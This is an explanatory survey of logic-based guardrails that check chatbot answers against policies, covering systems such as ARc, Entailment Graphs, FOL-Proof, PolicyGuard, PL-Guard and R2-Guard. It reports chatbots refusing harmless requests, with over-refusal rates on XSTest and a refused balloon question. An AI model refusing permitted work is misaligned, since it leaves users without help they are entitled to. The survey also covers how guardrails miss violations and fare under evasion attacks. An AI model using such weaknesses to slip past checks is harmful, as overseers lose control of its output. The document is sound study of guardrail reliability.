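Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, studied a task closer to ARc's. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or leaves it open, much like ARc's Valid, Invalid and Satisfiable. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same ability would have been right 99.99% of the time.

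Kohli summarizes the overlap as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

Here *k* is the number of models, and φ is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they are identical. In this experiment φ was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. By the same formula, three judges would be equivalent to 1.7, and no number of them could be equivalent to more than 2.6. These figures may not hold for ARc, because translating a sentence differs from judging it. Kohli also chose many sentence pairs on which people disagree, and counted the majority opinion of 100 people as correct, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

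Chen (2026) notes in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that a system that always returns one of its members' answers can be right only when at least one member is right. Adding models helps only to the extent that they fail on different questions. For ARc, the corresponding limit is the share of bad answers that every translator mistranslates in a way that leads to approval.

An operator could try to choose translators that differ more from one another. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models selected for diversity with other groups of similar ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers by majority vote on all ten benchmarks, but the reductions were mostly modest. They gave 0.2 fewer per 100 questions on TruthfulQA, 0.9 on MMLU-Pro and 4.3 on Humanity's Last Exam. On that last test, the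 hardest, they also left 5.5 more questions per 100 unanswered. This would be less of a problem for a guardrail than for most systems, because a guardrail can treat a missing answer as a deferral.

#### The policy model that all translations share

Redundant translation can't detect a mistake in the rules, because it compares readings of the answer, and even perfectly independent translators all use the same policy model. If the shop's first rule is missing its receipt condition, three models can translate the kettle answer correctly, and the pair still comes out Valid with a score of 3/3.

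The list of variables can also lead all the translators to make the same mistake. For example, if the list has no variable for a fake doctor's note, each translator may leave out "fake". Adding more translators won't fix this kind of error, because it comes from the policy model.

An and colleagues don't report how many of the ten remaining false approvals came from wrong rules and how many from shared misreadings. The policy models in this test were unvetted, so wrong rules could well be a cause. On the Ryanair policy, vetting the policy model removed both false approvals and raised recall, whereas redundant translation lowers recall. This suggests that an operator should vet the policy model before adding more translations, although two false approvals are very little evidence.

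### What redundancy costs

ARc calls three language models for every answer it checks, and An and colleagues report an average delay of 5 to 15 seconds. The models run at the same time, so the delay depends more on the slowest one than on how many there are, but the operator still pays for three calls. The solver adds little delay by comparison. In VERGE, which also generates three formulas per claim, a call to the solver Z3 took less than 0.2 seconds on average, while a full round of checking took 15 to 30 seconds for answers with more than 20 claims.

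A chatbot's users will notice the delay. Many chatbots display an answer word by word as the model writes it, but AWS doesn't support this with ARc, which needs the complete answer before it can start. Validation takes longer when the policy model has more variables. AWS charges for each validation request whatever the verdict, so customers pay even when the result is TranslationAmbiguous. AWS suggests storing the results for repeated questions.

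### Choosing a threshold

With three translations, a pair's score can only be 1/3, 2/3 or 3/3. Any threshold above 2/3 therefore has the same effect as 3/3, and an operator has few settings to choose from.

The choice depends on how much worse a false approval is than a deferral, which here means passing an answer to staff instead of approving it. A deferral costs about the same whether the answer was right or wrong, since someone has to read it either way. If *f* is the cost of a false approval and *d* the cost of a deferral, the total cost is

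*f* × false approvals + *d* × deferrals

The following table gives both counts for the 1,689 decisions in the test.

| Setting | False approvals | Deferrals |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 27 | 1,345 |
| Three translations, threshold 2/3 | 14 | 1,484 |
| Three translations, threshold 3/3 | 10 | 1,510 |
| No guardrail, staff check every answer | 0 | 1,689 |

Moving from one translation to the 3/3 setting prevents 17 false approvals and adds 165 deferrals, so it is worthwhile if a false approval is more than about 10 times as bad as a deferral. Moving from 3/3 to having staff check everything prevents the last 10 false approvals and adds 179 deferrals, which is worthwhile if a false approval is more than about 18 times as bad. This assumes that staff make no mistakes. The 2/3 setting is not the best choice at any ratio.

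On these figures, redundant translation is worthwhile only if a false approval costs between 10 and 18 times as much as a deferral. A shop that loses the price of a kettle on a false approval might be below that range, and a lender that could promise a customer 0% interest is probably far above it. The LLM judge with extended thinking narrows the range to between about 13 and 18, because it would be cheaper than any of the ARc settings at lower ratios.

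The range would be much higher for a chatbot that gave valid answers more often. If 95% of the answers were valid instead of 67%, and ARc's recall and false-positive rates stayed the same, 3/3 would be the best ARc setting for ratios between about 80 and 160. False approvals would be rarer, so each would have to do more harm to justify the extra deferrals.

These exact numbers are unreliable because they rest on 27 false approvals in one setting and 10 in another. An operator would get a better guide by repeating the calculation with their own policy model and a few hundred real questions. They would also need a different value for *d* if the system first tries to revise a rejected answer automatically, because a revision adds seconds of waiting and a few more model calls, and some answers would never reach the staff.

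## Can a wrong translation be caught without a vote?

A vote over translations fails when the most common translation is wrong. Acar and Goldweber give an example from AWS, where they had a language model translate a cloud-security rule ten times. The rule requires every method of an "API gateway stage" to keep a log. (A stage is a published version of an interface between programs, and its methods are the kinds of request it accepts.) Four of the translations amounted to "if the stage has any methods, they all keep logs". Three amounted to "the stage has at least one method, and they all keep logs". The other three fell into two smaller groups. The group of four wins the vote, but its formula is wrong because it accepts a stage with no methods, while AWS treats a stage with no logging set up as a violation.

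Researchers have tried several ways to catch wrong translations without a vote among multiple translations. Each still relies on a language model or a hand-written grammar to determine what the English means.

### Ordering translations by strength

Acar and Goldweber's method, Entailment Graphs, sorts the candidate formulas by logical strength instead of popularity. A solver groups equivalent candidates, then works out which groups entail which others. In the resulting graph, arrows lead from stronger formulas to weaker ones.

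Up to this point the English rule plays no part. To bring it in, the program asks a language model about the gap between two neighbouring formulas. Suppose formula A is stronger than formula B, and A is strict enough for the rule. The gap consists of the situations that B allows and A forbids. Every situation that B allows is either one that A allows too, and therefore complies with the rule, or one in the gap. So B is strict enough if, and only if, everything in the gap complies with the rule. In symbols, where S is the rule's intended meaning and K is the context in which it applies:

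if A ∧ K ⊨ S, then B ∧ K ⊨ S exactly when (B ∧ ¬A) ∧ K ⊨ S

The downward search starts from the strongest candidates and moves to weaker ones while the model answers that the cases only the weaker formula allows comply with the rule. It ends at the weakest candidates that suffice for the rule. The upward search starts from the weakest candidates and moves to stronger ones while the model answers that the rule guarantees what the stronger formula adds. It ends at the strongest candidates that the rule implies.

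Acar and Goldweber proved, and checked in Lean, that both results are safe if the model never wrongly answers yes. A wrong "no" only stops a search early, so the downward search returns a stricter formula than necessary and the upward search returns a less informative one.

#### What counts as authenticated?

Their main example is the rule "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated", which leaves open what counts as authentication. Suppose a language model proposes four formulas:

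- **Certificate + token:** every request uses a connection on which both sides present certificates, and carries a signed token that authorizes payments.
- **Certificate + address:** every request uses such a connection and comes from an approved network address.
- **Certificate:** every request uses such a connection.
- **Any credential:** every request carries a password-like key, a token or a certificate.

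"Certificate + token" and "certificate + address" each entail "certificate", which entails "any credential". Neither of the two-part formulas entails the other.

In one version of the example, the service handles card payments on an open network and must comply with the card industry's security standard, which here requires proof that a request is authorized to make payments. Some legitimate requests come from addresses outside any approved list, so the solver can rule out "certificate + address" without help. The downward search starts from "certificate + token". Dropping the token would admit requests that nobody has authorized to make payments, so the model rejects that change and the search stops. The upward search starts from "any credential". The model confirms that the context requires a certificate, and then that it requires the token. Both searches end at "certificate + token", so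 the context determines what the rule means.

In another version, the only context is that regulators require at least two independent layers of authentication. "Certificate + token" and "certificate + address" both suffice, and neither would with a layer removed. The upward search stops at "certificate" because the rule doesn't determine what the second layer has to be. The two results now differ, and a solver can express the difference as a formula stating that every request has a certificate, but at least one lacks a token and at least one comes from an unapproved address. The operator can then ask the rule's author whether some other second layer would do.

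The upward search's answer is doubtful, though, because a token and an approved address would also make two layers without a certificate. Anyone who relied on "certificate" as a guarantee could be assuming a protection the service doesn't have. This is a teaching example, not a test result, but it shows that a wrong "yes" is easy to miss when it sounds reasonable.

#### Why a sufficient formula is enough

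A formula that enforces a rule doesn't need to be equivalent to the rule, but it is safer for it to be too strict than too weak. An overly strict formula blocks some harmless configurations, and an engineer will probably complain, while an overly weak one lets an insecure configuration go live. The downward search therefore gives the right kind of formula for enforcement, even when the rule remains ambiguous.

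A guardrail like ARc would need the upward search for its rules and premises and the downward search for the conclusion. Acar and Goldweber tested only the choice of a sufficient formula for cloud-security rules, without any chatbot answers. They didn't test the two searches together, and they leave pairs of assumptions and guarantees to future work.

#### The study

In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten candidate formulas for each of 64 AWS rules. For 44 of the rules, all the candidates were equivalent, so there was no choice to make. For the other 20, an expert deployed compliant and non-compliant configurations to AWS to find out what each rule actually allows, then judged the choices.

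| Method | Matches the expert's formula | Safe but too strict | Unsafe | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment Graph | 18 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Universal Self-Consistency | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Majority vote | 8 | 7 | 5 | 0 |
| Same model, no graph | 6 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

In Universal Self-Consistency, a language model sees the rule and all the candidates and picks the one most consistent with the rest. This method made an unsafe choice in 10% of cases, compared with 25% for the majority vote.

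For the last row, Acar and Goldweber asked the same model about each whole formula instead of the gaps, and kept the weakest formula it accepted. This method was unsafe in 25% of cases, and in another 30% the model rejected every candidate. In three cases it accepted one formula but rejected another that implies it. The model was the same, so the graph's advantage comes from asking smaller questions.

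A high safety score alone would prove little, because joining all ten candidates with "and" gives a formula at least as strict as any of them. Such a formula is as unhelpful as a guardrail that approves nothing. The 18 matches are better evidence because they show that the method was seldom stricter than necessary. But with only 20 cases, a method that made unsafe choices 14% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making none.

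Acar and Goldweber then added two altered versions of each rule, which gave 152 statements with competing translations. The same Claude model audited the choices and flagged 13 as suspect. They checked these by hand and confirmed that in three, the model had wrongly accepted a weaker formula. Two involved a setting that turns on encryption only if it reads "ENABLED". The model had also accepted "enabled", which leaves the data unencrypted. In the third, the model took the remark "(Node.js and Python only)" as a limit on the rule's scope, so the chosen formula let through a Java function that AWS would refuse to deploy. Three is a minimum, because nobody checked the 139 choices that the audit didn't flag.

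In the other ten flagged cases, none of the candidates was strict enough. In theory, the search should then return nothing, but the program skips the check on its starting formulas, so it returned a formula that was too weak. The method was safe for at most 98.0% of the statements if these cases count as abstentions, as Acar and Goldweber prefer, and for at most 91.4% if they are judged by what the program returned.

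Because the method doesn't check the starting formulas, it can also miss a misreading shared by all the candidates. When all ten candidates are equivalent, as they were for 44 of the 64 rules, the graph has no gaps, so the program never queries the model. A mistake common to all ten would then pass, as it would in a unanimous vote. Asking the model about the starting formulas would fix this in principle, but the model would have to judge whole formulas, which it did badly without the graph.

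Everything else depends on the model's yes answers about the gaps. The model gave 30 such answers in the 20 expert-judged cases. A solver using the expert's formulas could decide 23 of them and found one wrong. Only eight of the 30 came from the upward search, which ARc's rules and premises would need.

The questions also required about 28 model calls per rule, on top of those that wrote the candidates. The program asked the model 111 questions for the 20 rules, five times each, and took the majority answer, so it still relied on voting to settle each question. This is practical for a policy that a company translates once, but doing it for every chatbot answer would be slow and expensive compared with the three translations that ARc compares.

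### Measuring the model's uncertainty

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token as it writes. The entropy of these probabilities is low when one token gets nearly all the probability and high when many tokens share it, so high entropy might signal a mistake. *Grammars of Formal Uncertainty* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether token entropy could identify wrong SMT programs written by DeepSeek-V3. It measured how often a wrong program had higher entropy than a correct one, so a score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Token entropy scored between 0.52 and 0.70 on four sets of reasoning problems. It can miss a wrong translation because a model can give high probability to each token in a formula that doesn't match the sentence's meaning.

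Ganguly and colleagues proposed looking at the structure of the programs instead. They had a model write several SMT-LIB programs for the same problem and counted how often it took each option the grammar offers at every step, such as making a formula a comparison, an "and" or an "if ... then". The grammar entropy is low if one option dominates at each kind of choice, and high if the programs use many options about equally often. On StrategyQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, grammar entropy scored 0.71 for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.59 for token entropy.

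Their best-known score is 0.93, for OpenAI's o3-mini on the logic problems of ProofWriter. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because the published scores are consistent with a sample of 94 programs of which only one was wrong. On the same problems, grammar entropy scored only 0.54 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite. The most useful signal changed with the model and the task, so an operator would need labelled translations from their own policy to choose one.

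Neither kind of entropy compares a formula with the sentence it came from. If a model always translates "last month" as *days* ≤ 30, written the same way, the mistake causes no variation between programs, so entropy can't reveal it. Grammar entropy can also rise when the model writes one correct condition in several forms that a solver would find equivalent.

#### When translation itself costs accuracy

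The same experiments compared the models' direct answers with answers that Z3 calculated from their translations. On ProofWriter, where the text states every fact and rule, translation raised Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite's accuracy from 40.6% to 75.4%. On FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems in more natural English, it lowered o3-mini's accuracy from 94.5% to 50.0%. The effect also depended on the model, since translation lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on ProofWriter from 94.2% to 49.4%.

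Newer models have reduced the loss but not eliminated it. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, tested five of them, including GPT-5 Nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Translating the whole problem averaged 97.2% accuracy on ProofWriter, compared with 87.0% for step-by-step reasoning in English. On FOLIO, translation was still slightly less accurate, at 77.5% compared with 80.9%. Company policies state their rules explicitly, as ProofWriter does, but their wording is closer to FOLIO's.

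None of these figures measures whether the formulas were right. In their survey of the field, *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) point out that incorrect formulas can still lead to the correct answer. For example, if a model misreads a kettle as bought 21 days ago instead of 12, the customer with a receipt still gets the refund.

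### Trying the translation on examples

*Instantiation-based Formalization of Logical Reasoning Tasks using Language Models and Logical Solvers* (Raza and Milic-Frayling, 2025) describes a method called Semantic Self-Verification, which checks each translated rule against concrete examples. For each rule, a language model describes one situation that the rule should allow and one that it should forbid, and translates both into logic. The solver then tests whether the translated rule is satisfiable together with the allowed situation and unsatisfiable together with the forbidden one.

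One example comes from a law school admission test question about six repair technicians, in which Stacy repairs no type of machine that Yolanda repairs. A faulty translation requires only that there is *some* type they don't both repair. The model describes a situation that the original rule forbids, in which both repair televisions. The faulty formula allows this, since they might not both repair radios, so it fails the check and the system tries to correct it. The correct formula, with "every type" in place of "some type", passes.

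Whether this check catches a wrong translation depends on which examples the model generates. Suppose the translation drops the receipt condition from the shop's refund rule, leaving *days* ≤ 30 → *refund*. The obvious allowed example is a customer with a receipt who returns a kettle after 12 days and gets a refund. The obvious forbidden example is the same customer being refused. The faulty rule passes both tests. To expose the error, the model would have to generate an example in which the manager refuses a refund to a customer who returns an item within 30 days without a receipt.

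With GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, the method verified answers to 21.7% of 230 law school questions, or about 50. Of these answers, 94% were correct by the original labels, and all were correct after Raza and Milic-Frayling fixed faulty labels. Finding no errors in 50 answers is still consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. On the easier ProofWriter problems, the method verified 75.2% of the answers.

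With the weaker GPT-3.5, the method missed five wrong answers. In two cases, there were too few examples. One formula had merged "nice" and "kind" into a single predicate, and no example described someone who was one but not the other. In another case, the model turned "Fiona is quiet" into "Fiona is not quiet" in both the rule and the example, so the two agreed. In the remaining two, the model had invented extra rules. Testing rules one by one can't detect extra or missing rules.

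The method thus relies on the model to judge concrete cases better than it writes general rules. A sample of failed verifications gives some support for this, since the formulas alone were wrong in 53.3% and the examples alone in 10%. But both were wrong in another 23.3%, so the examples were wrong in a third of the failures. When people write their own tests for a policy model, they provide the expected result, which removes the risk that the same language model makes the same mistake twice.

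### Translating back into English

A formula can also be translated back into English and compared with the original sentence. In a stricter version, which Amrollahi and colleagues used on Texas law, a model translates the new sentence into a second formula, and a solver compares the two formulas.

Clark and Katz (2026), in *FOL-Proof*, point out that translating a formula back into English and then into logic again can preserve a mistake. If "last month" has become *days* ≤ 30, a good translator will turn that into "at most 30 days ago", and then back into *days* ≤ 30. The two formulas match even though both are wrong.

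An experiment tested several checkers on correct formulas for ProofWriter sentences and on copies with a single change, such as a removed negation. One checker translated each formula into English and back, and accepted it if the result matched the formula it started with. It accepted 90.3% of the correct formulas but rejected only 22.0% of the altered ones. This check never uses the original sentence, so if the translator were flawless, every altered formula would come back unchanged and the checker would reject none of them.

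On a set of longer sentences, the same kind of check rejected 98.8% of the altered formulas but also 99.1% of the correct ones, because the models did not keep the formula intact during the check. Clark and Katz used small models from 2024, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current systems.

Comparing the back-translation with the original sentence helps catch wrong translations. One checker had a model judge whether each text covered every clause of the other. Averaged over correct and altered formulas, it was right 97.6% of the time on the simple sentences of PrOntoQA, but only 69.7% on ProofWriter. This method relies on both the model that writes the English and whoever compares the two texts. When people review a policy, ARc uses fixed "if ... then ..." templates instead of a model to write the English, but the reviewer still has to notice what is missing.

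### Working out the meaning from a grammar

Clark and Katz's system, FOL-Proof, checks a language model's translation without relying on the model's judgment. It uses the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar that linguists wrote by hand, to find a sentence's possible meanings. Fixed rules convert each meaning into a logical formula, and Z3 tests whether the language model's formula is equivalent to any of these.

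"Every student saw a teacher" can mean that all the students saw the same teacher or that each saw a teacher, not necessarily the same one. FOL-Proof accepts a formula for either meaning. It rejects a formula if it has searched all the meanings it can convert into logic and none matches, so a rejected formula may still match a meaning it can't convert. It abstains if the grammar can't analyse the sentence or the search runs out of time.

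On 2,000 pairs of long sentences and formulas, half of them altered, FOL-Proof judged every pair correctly. The best LLM judge, again a small model, was right on 74.4%. FOL-Proof also agreed with the reference on 99.7% of 3,000 formulas that language models wrote for such sentences.

All ten disagreements were formulas that FOL-Proof accepted and the reference did not. Five of them came from sentences like "Some item is not refundable", for which FOL-Proof accepted a formula meaning "no item is refundable". The grammar permits that reading, but people rarely intend it. A shop's policy might contain the sentence "All sale items are not refundable", which can mean that none of them are or that not all of them are. Grammar alone can't determine which meaning the shop intended.

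This strictness makes FOL-Proof abstain on some correct translations. On ProofWriter, it accepted 77.8% of the correct reference formulas and abstained on the rest. Clark and Katz also paired it with a reasoning program that could answer a question only if FOL-Proof had approved the translation of every sentence involved. Every answer was right, but the program answered only 25.5% of the questions on ProofWriter, 56.7% on PrOntoQA and 70.2% on RuleTaker, a similar test. These tests use much simpler English than a staff handbook does.

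FOL-Proof relies on the grammar and the conversion rules being correct. The rules differ between tests because "the cat" names an individual in one test and means a kind of animal in another. Clark and Katz used a language model to help draft the rules for each test, then checked them on examples. A company would need to draft and check rules for its own policy in the same way.

It would also be limited by FOL-Proof's logic, which has no arithmetic and so can't express *days* ≤ 30 as a comparison. Vocabulary is another obstacle. Brunello and colleagues show that "Every student passed some exam" has several correct formalizations, including one with a predicate that links a student to an exam and one with a single predicate for having passed some exam. FOL-Proof matches predicates by spelling and word form, so it can't recognize that these formulas express the same thing. ARc settles the vocabulary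 by fixing the variables in advance, but customers don't use the policy's words. If one of them writes "I've still got the slip from the till", something has to connect that to the variable *receipt*, which a language model can usually do but FOL-Proof's grammar can't.

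## What if the facts a rule depends on are uncertain or vague?

Some guardrails use a language model mainly to answer narrow yes-or-no questions about the text, such as "Does the customer have the receipt?", and then combine the answers using explicit rules. Each question stands for a predicate, a statement about the text that is either true or false. The model can usually recognize different wordings of the same fact, such as "the slip from the till" for a receipt.

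Malik, Singh and Azad (2026), in *PolicyGuard*, describe a system of this kind that the technology company Fujitsu built to review non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), contracts that oblige a company to keep another's information secret. One rule flags contracts that treat unmarked information as confidential, because the recipient would then have to protect everything it reads or hears. The rule depends on five questions, here in shortened form:

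1. Does the definition of confidential information include written disclosures?
2. Must written disclosures carry a mark such as "Confidential"?
3. Does the definition include oral disclosures?
4. Must someone confirm oral disclosures in writing?
5. Does the contract waive marking altogether?

The system flags the contract if this formula is true:

(1 and not 2) or (3 and not 4) or 5

Suppose a contract covers documents and conversations, requires a stamp on documents, and doesn't mention confirming conversations. The answers are yes, yes, yes, no, no. The formula's second bracket is true, so the system flags the contract. A lawyer who disagrees can check whether an answer or the formula is wrong. Another rule included a question about whether information had to be marked "at the time of disclosure", a condition nobody had intended. The reviewers reworded that question without changing the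 formula.

### Answering questions instead of translating claims

ARc's translating model has to pick the variables, set their values, and separate premises from conclusions. In the question-based design, people or a stronger model make these choices in advance. The model that reads the text only answers yes-or-no questions, so it can't write a malformed formula or put a conclusion among the premises. It can still answer wrongly, and the rules can be wrong or lack a question they need.

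The drawback of yes-or-no questions is that they can't leave a fact undecided. If a chatbot's answer doesn't mention the receipt, ARc's solver checks both possibilities, but a model that has to answer yes or no will probably answer no. That works for contracts, since a contract that never mentions marking doesn't require it, but a customer may have a receipt that the text doesn't mention. One remedy is to ask separately whether the text states that the customer has the receipt and whether it states that they don't. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that PolicyGuard has no separate way to represent missing information.

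When every fact is settled, the solver has only one case to check. PolicyGuard evaluates its formulas in Z3, but with its five answers fixed, a spreadsheet could do the same check. ARc's solver, by contrast, had to check every possible number of credits at the park gate.

A richer logic can still help with exceptions. In *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026), a language model estimates the predicates and an answer-set solver works out which outcomes the policy allows. A general rule can then hold unless an exception applies, as in Catala.

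### Uncertain facts and vague words

A customer writes, "I bought the kettle about a month ago." It is uncertain whether that was within 30 days, but the order date would settle it. If the shop accepts returns only "in good condition" and the kettle has a scratch, people who can all see the scratch may still disagree about whether the condition is good.

*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) distinguishes vagueness, where a word has one meaning with no sharp boundary, from ambiguity, where a word has several separate meanings. "Harmful" is both ambiguous and vague. It can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, and even if a policy specifies emotional harm, some cases will be borderline.

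Uncertainty and vagueness call for different numbers. According to *On the evolution of the concept of probability* (2026), a probability expresses confidence in a statement whose meaning is fixed, while fuzzy logic expresses how well a situation fits a concept that comes in degrees. A language model's score doesn't distinguish between them. The model might give 0.6 to both "the customer bought the kettle within 30 days" and "the kettle is in good condition". More information could settle the first, but settling the second requires deciding what the shop means by "good".

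### Calculating with probabilities

Chatterji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PL-Guard*, keep the model's uncertainty instead of rounding each answer to yes or no. Their guardrail shows a language model the user's request, the chatbot's response and a predicate, and asks whether the predicate is true. It then reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word, and rescales them to add up to 1:

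p = q(True) / (q(True) + q(False))

If the model gives 0.45 to "True", 0.15 to "False" and the rest to other words, p is 0.45/0.60 = 0.75.

These probabilities go into ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts can have probabilities. One of PL-Guard's rules, with shortened names, detects needless refusals:

`over_refusal :- benign_context, response_refuses.`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the comma means "and". In a published example, a user asks how to blow up a balloon and the chatbot refuses. The model gives 0.867 to "the response refuses" and 0.621 to "the context is benign". ProbLog multiplies them:

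0.867 × 0.621 ≈ 0.54

PL-Guard acts on any rule that scores above 0.5. It first checks the rules for unsafe compliance, which means giving harmful help. If one scores above 0.5, it instructs the chatbot to refuse or rewrite. Otherwise it checks the rules for over-refusal, and if one of those scores above 0.5, it instructs the chatbot to answer helpfully. If no rule in either group does, it recommends keeping the original response. The balloon question scored just above 0.5, and the user got an answer.

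Multiplying the probabilities of two facts is correct only if the facts are independent. Suppose the model gives 0.7 to "the request is harmful" and 0.7 to "the response gives harmful instructions". The product is 0.49, so the response passes, although the model rates each fact as more likely than not. Depending on how the facts are related, the true probability of both could be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7. Harmful instructions mostly follow harmful requests, so the true probability is likely near the top of that range, and the product is too low.

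Combining many rules can have the opposite effect and block a response that no single rule gives much reason to block. If eight unsafe-compliance rules used separate facts and each scored 0.1, the probability that at least one holds would be 1 − 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.57, which is enough to block the response. PL-Guard avoids this by basing its decision on the highest-scoring rule alone.

The scores are also unreliable. Chatterji and colleagues did not calibrate them, so a score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the model is right 70% of the time. In a second example, a user asks how to get another person's official record. The model gives 0.060 to "harmful request" and 0.107 to "harmful response", and ProbLog multiplies them to get 0.006. The arithmetic is right, but no predicate covers privacy or permission. Chatterji and colleagues propose adding such predicates, though they concede that the response, which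 sent the user to the proper government office, was arguably safe.

#### Rules that can bend

PL-Guard's facts are uncertain but its rules are strict. In an earlier design, Kang and Li (2025), in *R2-Guard*, made the rules flexible too. Their guardrail starts with classifiers that estimate how likely a text is to fall into categories such as self-harm or violence, and how likely it is to be unsafe overall. Rules such as "self-harm → unsafe" then adjust the overall estimate, and each rule has a weight. In the version that uses a Markov logic network, the system lists every combination of true and false categories and scores each one as follows:

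score = (probability from the classifiers) × e^(total weight of the rules it obeys)

Take one category, self-harm, at 0.45, an overall "unsafe" estimate of 0.48, and the single rule "self-harm → unsafe" with a weight of 1.

| Self-harm | Unsafe | Probability from the classifiers | Obeys the rule | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.55 × 0.52 = 0.286 | Yes | 0.777 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 × 0.48 = 0.264 | Yes | 0.718 |
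| Yes | No | 0.45 × 0.52 = 0.234 | No | 0.234 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.45 × 0.48 = 0.216 | Yes | 0.587 |

The two "unsafe" rows make up 1.305 of the 2.316 total, so the estimate rises from 0.48 to 0.56. In Kang and Li's own example, which has more categories and rules, the estimate rises from 0.48 to 0.63. The number of combinations doubles with each new category, so a second version of the method handles loosely related groups of categories separately.

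Across six sets of test prompts, R²-Guard averaged 0.882 on a measure that combines precision and recall over all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. Taking the highest score from the same classifiers gave 0.833. The 35 rules that directly link a category to "unsafe" raised this only to 0.841. Most of the gain came after Kang and Li added 17 rules relating the categories to each other, for example that instructions for self-harm count as self-harm.

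R²-Guard also caught an average of 98.7% of harmful prompts under several attacks designed to evade guardrails, compared with 74.7% for the classifiers alone. That test contained no harmless prompts, so it couldn't measure false alarms.

Flexible rules suit broad safety categories because the connections between those categories have unwritten exceptions. They are less suitable for a refund policy such as "no refund after 30 days", because the shop chose that rule and a guardrail shouldn't treat breaking it as merely unlikely.

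### PL-Guard against an LLM judge

Chatterji and colleagues tested PL-Guard on XSTest, which contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe prompts, many of which sound dangerous. All four set-ups used the same chatbot, Phi-3, a Microsoft model from 2024 with 14 billion parameters. A separate model, Qwen3.5, judged the final responses.

| Set-up | Unsafe compliance (of 200) | Over-refusal (of 250) |
|---|---|---|
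| No guardrail | 22.0% (44) | 2.0% (5) |
| Policy added to the chatbot's prompt | 0.0% (0) | 33.2% (83) |
| LLM judge | 6.0% (12) | 5.2% (13) |
| PL-Guard | 0.5% (1) | 14.4% (36) |

Compared with the judge, PL-Guard prevented 11 more harmful responses and caused 23 more needless refusals. On this mix of prompts, PL-Guard is the better choice if a harmful response is more than about twice as bad as a needless refusal. If a harmful response is more than 47 times as bad, putting the policy in the prompt is better still. PL-Guard took roughly 30 seconds per prompt, about as long as the judge.

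The test doesn't show that the rules made the difference. The judge was also Phi-3, a weak model by current standards, and it answered only safe or unsafe, with no threshold to adjust. A judge that gave True and False scores for a single question, "Is this response unsafe?", might have reached a similar balance at a stricter threshold. The instructions for the final rewrite also differed. The chatbot received the policy, its earlier response and the judge's reason after a judge's verdict, but after a PL-Guard verdict it received a list of rules with names like "unsafe compliance" and their probabilities. That list alone may have made it more cautious.

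### Fewer false alarms in contracts

PolicyGuard's test is closer to a company's real work. Malik and colleagues checked five real NDAs against 95 guidelines from a company's internal playbook, which gave 475 decisions. Company staff supplied or verified the correct answers. PolicyGuard used GPT-4.1 to answer its questions, and was compared with GPT-4.1 given each guideline and the full contract, using four different prompts.

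| Method | Accuracy | F1 on non-compliant cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always answer "compliant" | 86.5% | undefined |
| Direct prompt | 75.8% | 42.2% |
| Best prompt by F1 (legal reasoning) | 73.2% | 42.9% |
| PolicyGuard | 93.4% | 73.7% |

Accuracy is misleading here because a program that labelled every decision compliant would be more accurate than every prompt. The published shares imply that only 64 of the 475 decisions were non-compliant. (The paper's text gives the compliant share as roughly 70%, which doesn't match its results.) F1 is more informative because Malik and colleagues calculated it for the non-compliant cases alone.

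Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. The legal-reasoning prompt raised more than 100 and PolicyGuard about 20, so PolicyGuard saves lawyers a lot of reading. But the two methods missed nearly the same number of violations, and a missed violation is equivalent to a false approval. The recall figures for each contract imply that, in a typical run, PolicyGuard missed about 10 or 11 of the 64 violations and the prompt missed about 12.

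This may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues built the system. For each rule, they wrote a passage that breaks the guideline and checked that the rule fired. This test finds rules that fire too rarely, but only for the kind of violation in the passage.

Clearer rules also produced much of the gain, without a solver. In another experiment, a prompt with only the raw guideline reached 76.1% accuracy. Adding PolicyGuard's rewritten rule, still in ordinary language, raised this to 84.4%. The full system, which also uses separate questions and an exact formula, reached 93.4%, so those two parts together added about as much as the rewriting.

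A stronger model also narrows the gap. On 40 of the guidelines and four of the contracts, Anthropic's document assistant Claude Cowork, running Opus 4.6, reached an F1 of 65.4% from the raw guidelines, compared with 70.8% for PolicyGuard running the older Sonnet 4.5. The playbook and contracts are confidential, so outsiders can't repeat the test.

### When the rules are a program

A rule might require a chatbot to pass a customer to a human once they have raised the same unresolved problem three times. Applying it means comparing each message with earlier ones and keeping count. In ARc, the policy model could have a variable for the number of repetitions, but the translating model would have to do the counting.

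Mazza and Levi (2026) argue in *SCOPE* that solver logic is too restrictive for policies like this. It can't use an earlier answer to determine the next question, count passages in a text, or repeat a check on parts of the text selected along the way. Their system, from the company Plurai, instead writes the policy as a Python program. The program asks a small language model narrow questions, uses ordinary code for exact work such as counting words, and combines the results.

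A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, creates the program through a search that starts with the whole policy as one question. When the program gets an example wrong, Opus 4.8 traces the error to a question or to the code, then rewords or splits the question or changes the code. Other copies of Opus 4.8 write new examples meant to expose differences between the program and the policy. Once the search ends, only the small model runs.

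Mazza and Levi tested the approach on four tasks:

- **Coaching:** decide whether an automated critic judged a short fitness message correctly under seven rules.
- **Escalation:** decide whether a support agent passed the user to a human exactly when the user had raised the same unresolved request at least three times.
- **Plan:** decide whether a research agent's plan, a few hundred characters in a very long log, follows three rules.
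- **Tile-match:** work out which tiles on a financial dashboard the user's last message refers to.

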